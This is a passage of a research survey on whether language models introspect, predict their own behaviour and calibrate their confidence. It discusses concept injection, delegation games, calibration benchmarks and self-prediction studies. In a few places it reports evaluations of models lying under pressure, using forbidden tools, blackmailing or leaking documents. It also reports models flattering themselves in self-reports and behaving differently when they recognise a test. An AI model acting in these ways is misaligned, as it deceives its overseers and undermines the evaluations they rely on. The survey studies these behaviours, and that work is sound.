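*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes a re-analysis that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. It covered 1,186 models on six of them and 4,569 models on six harder ones. One of the twelve was MMLU, where the research on pre-training loss had found a tipping point. Both findings could be right, because pooling thousands of models from different families could blur a threshold that is sharp within each family. Whether a jump is real therefore has to be settled case by case.

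### Four requirements at once

Lindsey's test also uses all-or-nothing scoring, since a trial fails if the reply misses any of the four requirements (detection, correct naming, detection before mention, and coherence). If each had the same probability, independently of the others, the joint score would be that probability to the fourth power:

| Probability of meeting each requirement | Joint score if independent | Lowest and highest possible joint score |
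| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | 0% to 50% |
| 70% | 24% | 0% to 70% |
| 90% | 66% | 60% to 90% |

If the four requirements are independent, raising the success rate on each from 50% to 70% adds 18 points to the joint score, and raising it from 70% to 90% adds 42. A joint score of 20%, like Opus 4.1's, would need only about 67% on each requirement. A model at 40% on each would have a joint score under 3% and about a one-in-four chance of failing all 50 trials, so it could score zero despite having quite a lot of partial ability.

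Independence is only an assumption, and the last column shows how much the joint score depends on it. If the same trials failed every requirement, the joint score would rise in step with the individual scores, with no apparent jump. If different trials failed each requirement, a model that passed each one on 50% or 70% of trials could have a joint score of zero.

The failures Lindsey describes suggest that the requirements are not independent. Weak injections mostly go unreported, while strong ones make the model incoherent, so a change that helps with one requirement can hurt another. Injections in late layers sometimes lead the model to mention the concept without recognising the injection, or before recognising it. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

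Models may also start to meet the requirements at different times. Singh and colleagues describe evidence that models can often tell that something is wrong without knowing what, and then guess a common word. If models learned to detect a concept first and name it later, Lindsey's score would stay near zero through the first change and rise during the second. The joint score is still right for anyone who needs a coherent report with the correct concept, but it can't show when each part of the skill appeared.

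Scoring only the detection requirement would not remove the problem, because a "yes" is itself all-or-nothing. Suppose an injection raises some internal signal that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and the model answers "yes" when the signal exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold gives 1% false alarms, then shifts of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 standard deviations produce detection rates of about 3%, 9%, 20% and 37%, so each equal increase in the signal raises the detection rate by more than the last.

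A model can also score higher just by lowering its threshold. In the same example, with a shift of one standard deviation, allowing 10% false alarms instead of 1% raises detection from 9% to 39%. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate rises from 8 points to 29, although the signal is no stronger. This could partly explain why some helpful-only variants did better.

### The best layer and strength for each model

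Models differ in depth and in how strongly they react to an injection, so comparing them at their best settings is fairer than using one setting for all. But the winner's curse applies to choosing layers and strengths, as it does to choosing prompts. If a weak model has a true success rate of 2% at each of 40 settings, and each setting is tested in 50 trials, the best result will be about 7% on average. The false alarm rate isn't inflated in this way because the no-injection condition has no settings to search.

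This can't account for the lead of Opus 4 and 4.1. All the models went through a search, and luck tends to raise the score of a model that is equally weak at every layer more than that of a model with a clear peak at one layer. If anything, luck would make the gap look smaller.

The search could also miss a model's peak. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at a limited number of layers, and Opus 4.1 succeeded mostly at one layer. An older model with an equally narrow peak between two tested layers would have looked much worse than it was. A finer search around each model's best setting, followed by new trials with new concepts, would address both problems.

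The choice of concepts matters too. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", but few of these appear on Lindsey's main list of 50 words, which includes "denim", "milk" and "xylophones". *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that averaging easy and hard cases can produce an apparent threshold even when each group improves more smoothly. Scoring each kind of concept separately could show whether older models already succeeded on the easiest ones.

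### Repeats on other models and later Claude research

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports an attempt to repeat Lindsey's result on a large model from Meta. There were no successes in 400 injection trials and no false alarms in 80 control trials. The experimenter tried many injection strengths and several layers, including layer 84 of 126, two thirds of the way through the model.

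The experimenter tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training. The result is good evidence that size alone doesn't produce successful reports on this test. But Anthropic's post-training can't be the only kind that works, because *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Google's far smaller Gemma-3-27B also detected many injections without false alarms. Those detections counted even if the model didn't name the concept.

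Llama 405B could also have partial ability despite scoring zero under Lindsey's criteria. If it met each of the four requirements 20% of the time, independently, it would succeed on 0.16% of trials, and 400 trials would produce no successes about half the time. Measuring the probability the model assigns to "yes" would be more informative, as it was when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the smaller Llama-3.3-70B.

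In December 2026, Shiller reported running the existing experiments on a wide range of models and testing explanations that don't involve introspection. Those explanations could account for much of what looks like introspection, and Shiller argues that researchers with access to the companies' own models now have to show that those models are different. Outsiders can't check this for Claude, because concept injection requires access to a model's activations.

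Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that can be active without Claude writing that word. Claude can report these patterns when researchers ask what it is thinking about, but it is less able to report others. This is newer evidence that Claude has some access to its own states. However, it concerns which states Claude can report rather than how often successive models notice an injection, so it can't extend Lindsey's comparison. Lindsey ran that comparison before the release of Sonnet 4.5, and it doesn't cover any of the models Anthropic has released since.

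### How to tell a jump from a steady rise

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump remains when using a continuous score, changing the prompts and separating results by difficulty, and whether anything inside the model changes before the jump appears. For concept injection, the easiest step is to publish a separate score for each of Lindsey's requirements, along with the probability of "yes" with and without an injection. If Opus 4's predecessors were already improving on some of these requirements, its success was at least partly the result of gradual improvement. If the scores were all flat and then rose together, a real jump would be more likely.

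Nine finished models are too few to settle this, and they differ in too many ways. Testing saved versions of one model throughout its training would hold many more factors constant. Evaluators would need many versions, since a large change between two neighbouring ones could still have been gradual. They should save versions during post-training as well as pre-training, because the base models Lindsey tested did no better than chance. Where the budget allows, they should also repeat the training from several random starting points, to learn whether a late arrival is typical or specific to one run. On open models, they could also track whether the detection circuit strengthens before the model's answers improve.

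All of these comparisons require equal elicitation effort for old and new models. For example, Rivera and Africa trained their models for the task, so comparing their detection rate with that of Opus 4.1, which Lindsey tested without such training and which also had to name the concept, would be unfair. A less obvious form of this bias occurs when an experimenter develops a prompt on the newest model and runs it unchanged on older ones.

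Because the same prompt can help one model and harm another, evaluators should search for the best setup for each model separately, trying the same number of candidate prompts, layers, injection strengths and training examples for each. The final test should use concepts that were not part of the search. The same nominal injection strength may also affect two models differently, so evaluators should check how much each injection changes what the model writes in ordinary conversation.

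Refusals need the same attention. Lindsey suggests that a small amount of training for introspection might remove differences that come only from quirks of post-training. Singh and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning may install a mechanism that works only for the task. Evaluators can partly address this risk by giving every model the same training in small steps and recording its score after each one. If Opus 3 caught up with Opus 4 after a few dozen examples, the gap between the released versions would probably be mostly due to elicitation. If Opus 3 needed many thousands of examples, or never caught up, that would be much better evidence that Opus 4 had something Opus 3 lacked.

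## Confidence and self-prediction games across model releases

Outsiders can't use concept injection to compare the leading companies' models. Ackerman designed two games that work through an ordinary API and ran them on 17 models that six developers released between February 2024 and August 2025.

In the Delegate Game, described earlier, a model answers a hard question or hands it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman shows the model a question it has already answered, tells it that its answer was wrong, and asks for a different answer. The model can't see its first answer, so to avoid repeating that answer, it has to work out what it would have said.

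Neither game relies on self-reports, which models can copy from human writing. Ackerman also asked models directly how likely they were to get each question right. In most cases, compared with decisions in the Delegate Game, these ratings depended more on how hard the question looked and less on how uncertain the model had actually been.

### Acting on confidence

Ackerman made four question sets from 447 science questions that require reasoning and 500 factual ones, using a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each. Each game began with 50 questions and the teammate's results on them. The model then made its choices on new questions.

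The correlation given earlier, at most about 0.3 between a model's decisions and whether it had been right beforehand, probably understates how well models use their confidence, because a confidently wrong model has no reason to hand the question over. For the multiple-choice sets, Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the model's earlier answer:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to option *i*. With four options, the entropy is 0 bits if one option has all the probability and 2 bits if all four have equal probability. The correlation between entropy and handing over reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, so entropy accounted for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Ackerman couldn't compute this correlation for GPT-5 or Opus 4.1 because they don't return token probabilities.

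Both correlations tended to be stronger in newer models. For the first, the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets and narrowly missed significance on the fourth. Ackerman ordered the models roughly by general ability, so it is unclear whether the correlations were stronger because the models were newer or because they were more capable.

Newer models do better partly because their answers are more consistent. When models chose to answer a question in the game, they gave a different answer from before nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models did so more often. Leaving out those questions shrinks the newer models' advantage but doesn't remove it.

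The models made poor use of whatever signal they had. A good player should beat both obvious strategies, answering everything and handing everything over. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5, from October 2024, did so, by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short factual ones. Models also followed misleading cues. Several were more likely to hand over factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

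### How a general tendency can look like a missing ability

Ackerman's first report on the Delegate Game, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, counted a model as successful if it was more accurate on the questions it chose to answer than on the whole set. Six of nine models succeeded on the multiple-choice science questions, typically gaining about 25 points, but the results on short factual questions were mostly negative. In the second report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, eight of 11 models gained accuracy on the science questions and only two did on the factual ones. Most models seemed able to judge their reasoning but not their memory.

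The gain in accuracy mixes up two things. Sensitivity is how well a model's decisions separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Bias is its general tendency to answer or hand over, whatever the question. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right before the game, and compare a bold version of it with a cautious one:

| Result before the game | Bold: answers | Bold: hands over | Cautious: answers | Cautious: hands over |
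| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right (30 questions) | 29 | 1 | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong (70 questions) | 57 | 13 | 17 | 53 |

If their answers stay the same in the game, the bold version gets 29 of 86 right, or 34%, which is only 4 points better than its 30% on the whole set. The cautious version gets 18 of 35 right, or 51%, a gain of 21 points. But they are about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart. Signal detection theory, the standard framework for separating bias from sensitivity, measures this as:

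*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of the 30 questions that the model answers, the false alarm rate is the share of the 70 that it answers, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The bold version has rates of 97% and 81% and a *d′* of 0.94. The cautious version has rates of 60% and 24% and a *d′* of 0.95. The same table works for direct questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks a model whether it knows the answer, and counts "yes" as a hit if the model's answer is right and a false alarm if it is wrong.

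Ackerman's breakdown of the failures on factual questions showed this kind of problem. GPT-4o answered too many questions, while Claude Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3 handed over too many. DeepSeek's model instead changed too many right answers to wrong ones during the game. Ackerman then switched to the Matthews correlation, which uses all four cells of the table, and most models showed the ability on each question set. The highest score was 0.32, before Ackerman removed surface cues.

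The Matthews correlation doesn't remove bias completely. It is 0.20 for the bold version above and 0.34 for the cautious one, even though their sensitivity is nearly equal. For two yes-or-no variables it is the same as an ordinary correlation, so the correlations with correctness in Ackerman's final paper probably share this weakness.

Scoring errors can also make a model appear to fail. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) checked an automatic scorer against 1,200 human judgements and found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The scorer failed when the correct answer was inside a longer sentence, so a wordy model would have looked more overconfident than a terse one.

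### GPT-5 and Opus 4.1

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest models in the comparison, did worse in the Delegate Game than the trend suggests. Bias may be enough to explain GPT-5's result. Ackerman tested four OpenAI models on four question sets each, and in 15 of the 16 cases the models were significantly too inclined to answer, with GPT-5 the most extreme. As with the bold version in the table, GPT-5's correlation could be low even if its sensitivity was not. Ackerman used the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to the model as people usually use it.

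Opus 4.1's results are harder to explain. When Ackerman let it give reasons for its decisions, it sometimes cited its score on the opening 50 questions, which the prompt did not give. It put that score at 11, 18 and 32 in different replies. Ackerman thinks its decisions may not follow a real internal signal, but they may instead follow one that poorly predicts which answers are right. Opus 4.1 was one of the two best models at noticing injected concepts, so doing well on that test doesn't mean a model will act sensibly on its confidence.

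### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

In the Second Chance Game, a model may change its answer just because the prompt is different. Ackerman measured this with a neutral prompt, which said that the earlier response had been lost and asked the model to choose again. If a model changes its answer at a rate *n* with the neutral prompt and *g* in the game, its score is:

(*g* − *n*) / (1 − *n*)

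A model that changes 20% of its answers with the neutral prompt and 60% in the game scores 0.5, which is about what the best models achieved.

A model could also raise its score without predicting itself, so Ackerman checked for three other strategies. A model that guessed at random would do no better than chance on questions it had initially got wrong. One that picked implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second, and one that made its choices noisier would increase their entropy. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more in the game and passed all three checks on both multiple-choice sets.

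GPT-4o Mini passed even though it is a small model from July 2024, so neither size nor a late release explains which models passed. Ackerman suspects that OpenAI's post-training helped. The checks require token probabilities, so Ackerman couldn't run them on GPT-5, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, and these newest models may have the ability too. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 failed only the check for noise, and a model that predicts itself could also make noisier choices.

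Self-prediction seems to be a separate skill from acting on confidence. In the second interim report, GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of self-prediction, yet it did worse than GPT-4o in the Delegate Game. When Grok 3 delegated a short factual question, it sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given, and this often matched its earlier answer. But in the Second Chance Game, it avoided its earlier answers to those questions no more often than with the neutral prompt, so apparently it could produce the information but not use it.

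All the models whose probabilities Ackerman could examine were more likely to change an answer they had been unsure of. A model that can predict itself should show the opposite pattern, because its confident answers are the easiest to predict and so should be the easiest to avoid. The models may have been able to predict these answers but unable to avoid repeating them, in which case the game understates their self-knowledge.

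### Predicting success before starting

Ackerman's games build on older research into calibration. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

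Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for such predictions without training them first. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python problems, then tried to solve them in separate conversations. The researchers measured bias as the average estimate minus the actual success rate, and sensitivity as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

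Every model was overconfident, and most had an AUROC above 0.5. Newer and larger Llama and GPT models did no better on either measure. Claude models improved on both as they became more capable, but most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues turned off reasoning in this experiment because a model that reasons could solve the problem before estimating its chances.

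In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each job. After seeing its earlier results, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. Sonnet's AUROC, which measures how well it told apart the jobs it could and couldn't do, did not improve, so its profit came from being more cautious in general. Opus 4, a newer and larger Claude model, did worse than all the Sonnet models.

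The trend was no clearer on longer tasks. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their estimates of success after every step of 499 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, were no better than the others at predicting their own success.

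### Measurements on models from 2026

Researchers have not repeated Ackerman's games on the latest models, but several have compared newer models' predictions with their results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had copies of three models review code that the same model had written for 100 difficult repairs. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for estimates before tasks that models carry out by typing commands into a computer. And Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. Their main results were:

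| Model | Task | Average predicted success | Actual success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Software repairs | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Software repairs | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Software repairs | 61% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | 80% | 42% |
| Tmax-9B | Command-line tasks | 77% | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | 86% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

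On the command-line tasks, GLM-5.2, the largest of the three models, is the least overconfident. But the models' predictions differ much less than their success rates, so GLM-5.2 is less overconfident mainly because it succeeds more often. If every release of a model predicts 80%, each will look better calibrated than the last as the actual success rate approaches 80%, even if the model learns nothing about itself.

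GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates of its chances on the conjectures were far too high but still helped rank them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The choice of conjectures also makes the model look more overconfident than it is, because Khaitan and colleagues had it list problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Such a list will contain many problems whose chances it happened to overrate.

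Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is another test whose design favours findings of overconfidence, because it accepted only questions that several leading models had got wrong. At first, every model had a calibration error above 80%. By August 2025, the four most accurate models had calibration errors from 34% to 72%, so models with similar accuracy could still differ greatly in calibration.

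The software repairs provide another way to separate bias from sensitivity. The three models had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64 when they could read the existing code but not the proposed repair, and 0.51 to 0.58 after reviewing the repair. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewers to look for bugs, the estimates became more realistic. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so only its bias changed. Rescaling its original estimates was enough to calibrate it much better. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which suggests better sensitivity, but with 100 tasks the difference was not statistically significant.

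The newest models do much better on some easier tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in July, was overconfident by only 0.1 points. The July models were also better at giving higher confidence to their correct answers. But GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's estimates on the conjectures were about 51 points too high, so good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, even for closely related models.

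ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, here the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the result, counted as 1 or 0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, where guessing at random with 25% confidence would give 0.1875. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models were not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, with scores of 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

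### Which parts have improved

The best evidence of gradual improvement comes from tests of whether models act on their confidence when answering questions. Some of this improvement could come from greater skill at the questions. Servajean and Servajean (2026) explain in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a model that is better at a task also has more information for judging its answers, so the sensitivity of its confidence can rise even if it uses that information no better than before. They recommend dividing the sensitivity of a model's confidence by the sensitivity of its answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model uses all the available information, and GPT-5 and two other models had ratios between 0.5 and 1 on three simple tasks. Ackerman's entropy measure is much less affected by skill because it compares a model's decisions with its own uncertainty, whether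 or not its answers were right. This measure also shows improvement, so models probably got somewhat better at using their confidence between early 2024 and mid-2025.

Bias varies more by developer than by release. In the Delegate Game, OpenAI's models answered too readily, while Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often. OpenAI's models did better in the Second Chance Game, and only Claude models steadily improved at predicting their success on Python problems. Post-training is the most likely reason for these differences, although no experiment has isolated its effect. If so, a developer's next model could lose one of these abilities without becoming less capable overall.

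There is no general trend across releases in how well models predict their success on longer tasks. The AUROCs from early 2026 were still close to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's was higher, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison. Newer models also haven't been consistently better at using their confidence to make good decisions. In the Delegate Game, only Sonnet 3.5 beat both obvious strategies, and several of the models that failed were released after it.

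A longer series of comparable results would help, but OpenAI's GPT-4 report was the last major release report to include calibration curves, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). Outsiders could extend Ackerman's series by running the same questions on each new release and on the old models, and reporting *d′* and bias separately. They would have to check that the test format doesn't handicap the older models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that its method of asking for confidence made older models less accurate at judging whether a text was faithful to its source, but not the leading models released after 2025.

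## Whether newer models' success is knowledge of themselves

A newer model can get better at predicting its own behaviour without learning anything specific to itself. It has usually been trained on more text about AI assistants, and it is better at working out what a test question is meant to measure. If most assistants give in when a user disputes their answer to a law question, a model that knows this can predict its own behaviour fairly well, but it could predict any other assistant's behaviour about as well.

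Suppose an old model predicts its own behaviour with 50% accuracy and another assistant's with 48%, while its successor gets 65% and 64%. Self-prediction has improved by 15 points, but its lead over prediction of the other assistant has shrunk from two points to one. An evaluator who measured only self-prediction would report a large gain in self-knowledge.

Newer models may also talk about inner states more convincingly only because they were trained on more text in which people introspect. In a discussion of *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, one reader describes learning from such text as training in acting.

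### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar designed *Strangers to Themselves* to tell these explanations apart. They measured models' behaviour on nine evaluations. Three use exam questions and record how often a model gets them right, abandons a right answer when challenged, or picks an answer it thinks is wrong because that answer earns more points. Others cover demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole, lying under pressure, and the use of forbidden tools. In two, the model plays an airline's customer service agent while a simulated user keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. In the last, an AI agent has the chance to blackmail someone or leak documents.

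Each evaluation measures the model's rate separately in 7 to 33 test conditions, such as exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar scored predictions by their correlation with those rates, so a model gets credit for predicting where it behaves worse even if all its estimates are too low.

They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier ones: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning, making 12 entries in total. They chose prompts on one set of conditions, wrote down their main claims, and then scored the remaining conditions once.

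They varied both the information in the question and whose behaviour it was about:

| Information given | Who predicts | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record on other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record on other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
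| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody; the average is the prediction | 0.53 |

Models predicted better with more information, but no better when predicting themselves. When the exact questions were shown, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 was small enough that it could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted another model better than that model predicted itself when both read the same record.

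The 0.35 makes other models look better than they are, because an average of many answers has less noise than a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers about itself against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of the other models.

That comparison also counts against an objection to using the question about AI agents in general as a control. A model might answer that question by thinking of itself, as people often do when asked what "most people" would do. Its general answer would then contain self-knowledge, which the control would hide. If so, its answers should fit its own behaviour clearly better than other models' behaviour, but they fit it hardly any better.

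Models differ most on the two airline tests, so a model has the most to know about itself there. Models predicted themselves better from the exact questions than from the general question, scoring 0.11 against −0.09 on one test and 0.22 against 0.02 on the other. But these numbers are very noisy, with only seven conditions per model, and the other models' averaged answers predicted a model about as well as its own answers did (0.24 and 0.21).

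The general question's largest lead over self-prediction was on forbidden tools, where it scored 0.43 and self-prediction scored 0.06. Models kept denying that they would use the tools, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general. So some of the general question's advantage comes from these denials.

Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that other models' behaviour could predict and still found a correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) between item-by-item self-predictions and behaviour. Most of it came from demographic bias and sycophancy. The correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the models may be reading the questions well in ways that other models' behaviour doesn't capture.

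Asking models about themselves did consistently make their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves higher estimates.

### Frontier models against small ones

Several frontier models never misbehaved on some of the agentic tests, which left no pattern to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared the two groups on the other four evaluations, which use only text and one or two exchanges. The correlation for the frontier models' self-reports was 0.02 higher than for the small models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. With the exact questions, the frontier models scored 0.36 and the small models 0.32.

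The frontier models' predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the frontier models' own behaviour. Turning on reasoning improved the predictions of two of the three frontier models, but it improved their answers about AI agents in general just as much. We would expect this if more capable models know more about AI assistants but little more about themselves.

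The interval is wide, and Blandfort and Pawar say they can't rule out a small improvement. An increase of 0.17 would matter a good deal when the starting point is near zero. They also chose the prompts using the small models, which could put the frontier models at a disadvantage, although a separate check suggested that choosing prompts for each frontier model would have added little. Most of the small models are also recent, so the comparison is mainly of size and is only indirect evidence about successive releases.

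Better prompts wouldn't fix another limitation. If a frontier model behaves well because it recognises a test, its measured behaviour differs from its behaviour elsewhere, so an honest prediction of what it would do in real use could count as an error.

### A top model and a small one with the same opinion of themselves

Variengien found a similar pattern in models released since. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capability Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest public model, so the scores should have been far apart if the models had based them on their actual abilities.

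Recent models mostly guessed too low. Variengien then gave them web access and coding tools to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released later, an inference anyone who knew the date could make.

Variengien suspects that models learn to describe themselves largely from text about earlier models. This would explain the low estimates, since the models in that text were weaker. A new model could then describe itself more accurately just by training on newer text.

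Variengien describes the results as quick, and they don't show that the models lack all knowledge of their abilities. A person may know which problems they can solve without knowing where they would fall on an unfamiliar scale. Sorting individual problems, as in the confidence tests, is a different task from placing oneself on a scale.

### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Comparing a model with an outside predictor has a subtler flaw. Binder and colleagues found that Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did after both were trained on the same examples. But the two models had originally learned from different data, and a model is more similar to itself than to any other. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared very similar models, including versions of the same OLMo model that differ only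 in their random starting point.

They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no special training. In the first experiment, they used pairs of sentences that differ slightly, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares how likely the model is to produce each sentence:

Direct = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

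For the other measure, they asked the model a question, such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and compared the log probabilities of its possible answers, "1" and "2". When a question showed both sentences, they averaged over both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match a nearly identical model's.

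Song and colleagues began with 1,048 pairs and looked for introspection in the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. All the models scored above chance on grammar by both measures. But the two measures agreed only weakly within the same model, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. In a second experiment, they asked models which of two words better continues a text, and again found no advantage for a model predicting itself beyond what similarity between models would explain.

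But their control can hide real access. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.5 with its own probabilities because it uses them to answer, and everything else in its answers is noise. If a near-twin's probabilities correlate at 0.9 with the model's, the model's answers will correlate at 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 with the twin's probabilities. A gap of 0.05 is easy to miss. And because the size of the gap depends on how similar the two models are, a regression that removes the effect of similarity could also remove the evidence of access.

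The weak agreement between the two measures is therefore better evidence against introspection than the lack of an advantage over near-twins. If the models' answers drew on their own probabilities at all, they did so only a little. The answers could have come from training text about grammar.

The effect of size also fits the rival explanation. In Song and colleagues' grammar tests, models below 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared probabilities, while larger models did better when asked directly. So the larger models were better at answering questions about language, but they showed no special access to their own probabilities. These models are all at least two years old, and nobody has published the same comparison for the 2026 models.

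### Habits and current states

Lindsey's distinction between self-modelling and introspection answers some of these results, because they concern a model's habits and not its current internal state. Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might be capable of one and not the other. When a model is about to write a particular word, something in its activations represents that word, and training could connect a report to that representation. But how often a model does something across hundreds of conversations isn't in its activations during any one of them. The model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact, and nothing in ordinary training rewards learning it.

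So Lindsey could be right about Claude while Blandfort and Pawar are right about self-description. Grammar is harder to set aside, because a model computes something close to the relevant probabilities while reading the two sentences in the question.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues also question the evidence about current states. They argue that a test of introspection must require both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that nobody could get the answer from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own state, such as "my normal state has changed", and bases its report on that representation.

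They explain the second condition with a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some threshold. The rule could detect injections reliably, and its output would depend directly on the internal state, but it doesn't monitor that state in any interesting sense. A real self-monitor could give exactly the same reports, so researchers can't tell the two apart by accuracy alone. They would need a test on which the two behave differently and, in the end, evidence from inside the model.

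Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is demanding. Some philosophers think people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand other people's, and a model could much more easily have self-knowledge of that kind.

### Labels that the words alone can predict

Singh and colleagues first re-examined tests in which a model predicts labels that come from its own activations. In a 2025 study, Ji-An and colleagues picked a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and sorted sentences into two groups by how far each sentence's activations lay along it. They showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Since the labels came from the model's activations, success seemed to show that the model had access to them.

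Singh and colleagues trained a classifier only on the model's word embeddings, before its layers had processed them. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, the classifier did as well as the model or better. They also made a meaningless direction by training it on randomly shuffled labels. For this direction, the model did little better than if it had always guessed the more common label.

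They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. There, the prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model had to predict how strongly its activations favoured the known fact and the false claim, each on a three-level scale. A classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" did as well or better:

| Model and belief | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
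| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B, known fact | 46% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, false claim | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma-3-27B, known fact | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-27B, false claim | 42% | 50% |

Because the classifier succeeded, the test can't show whether the models relied on the words or on their activations. The shuffled labels are weaker evidence than they may seem, because there is no reason for a model to track an arbitrary direction. Similarly, people can report their anger but not the activity of a random set of their neurons.

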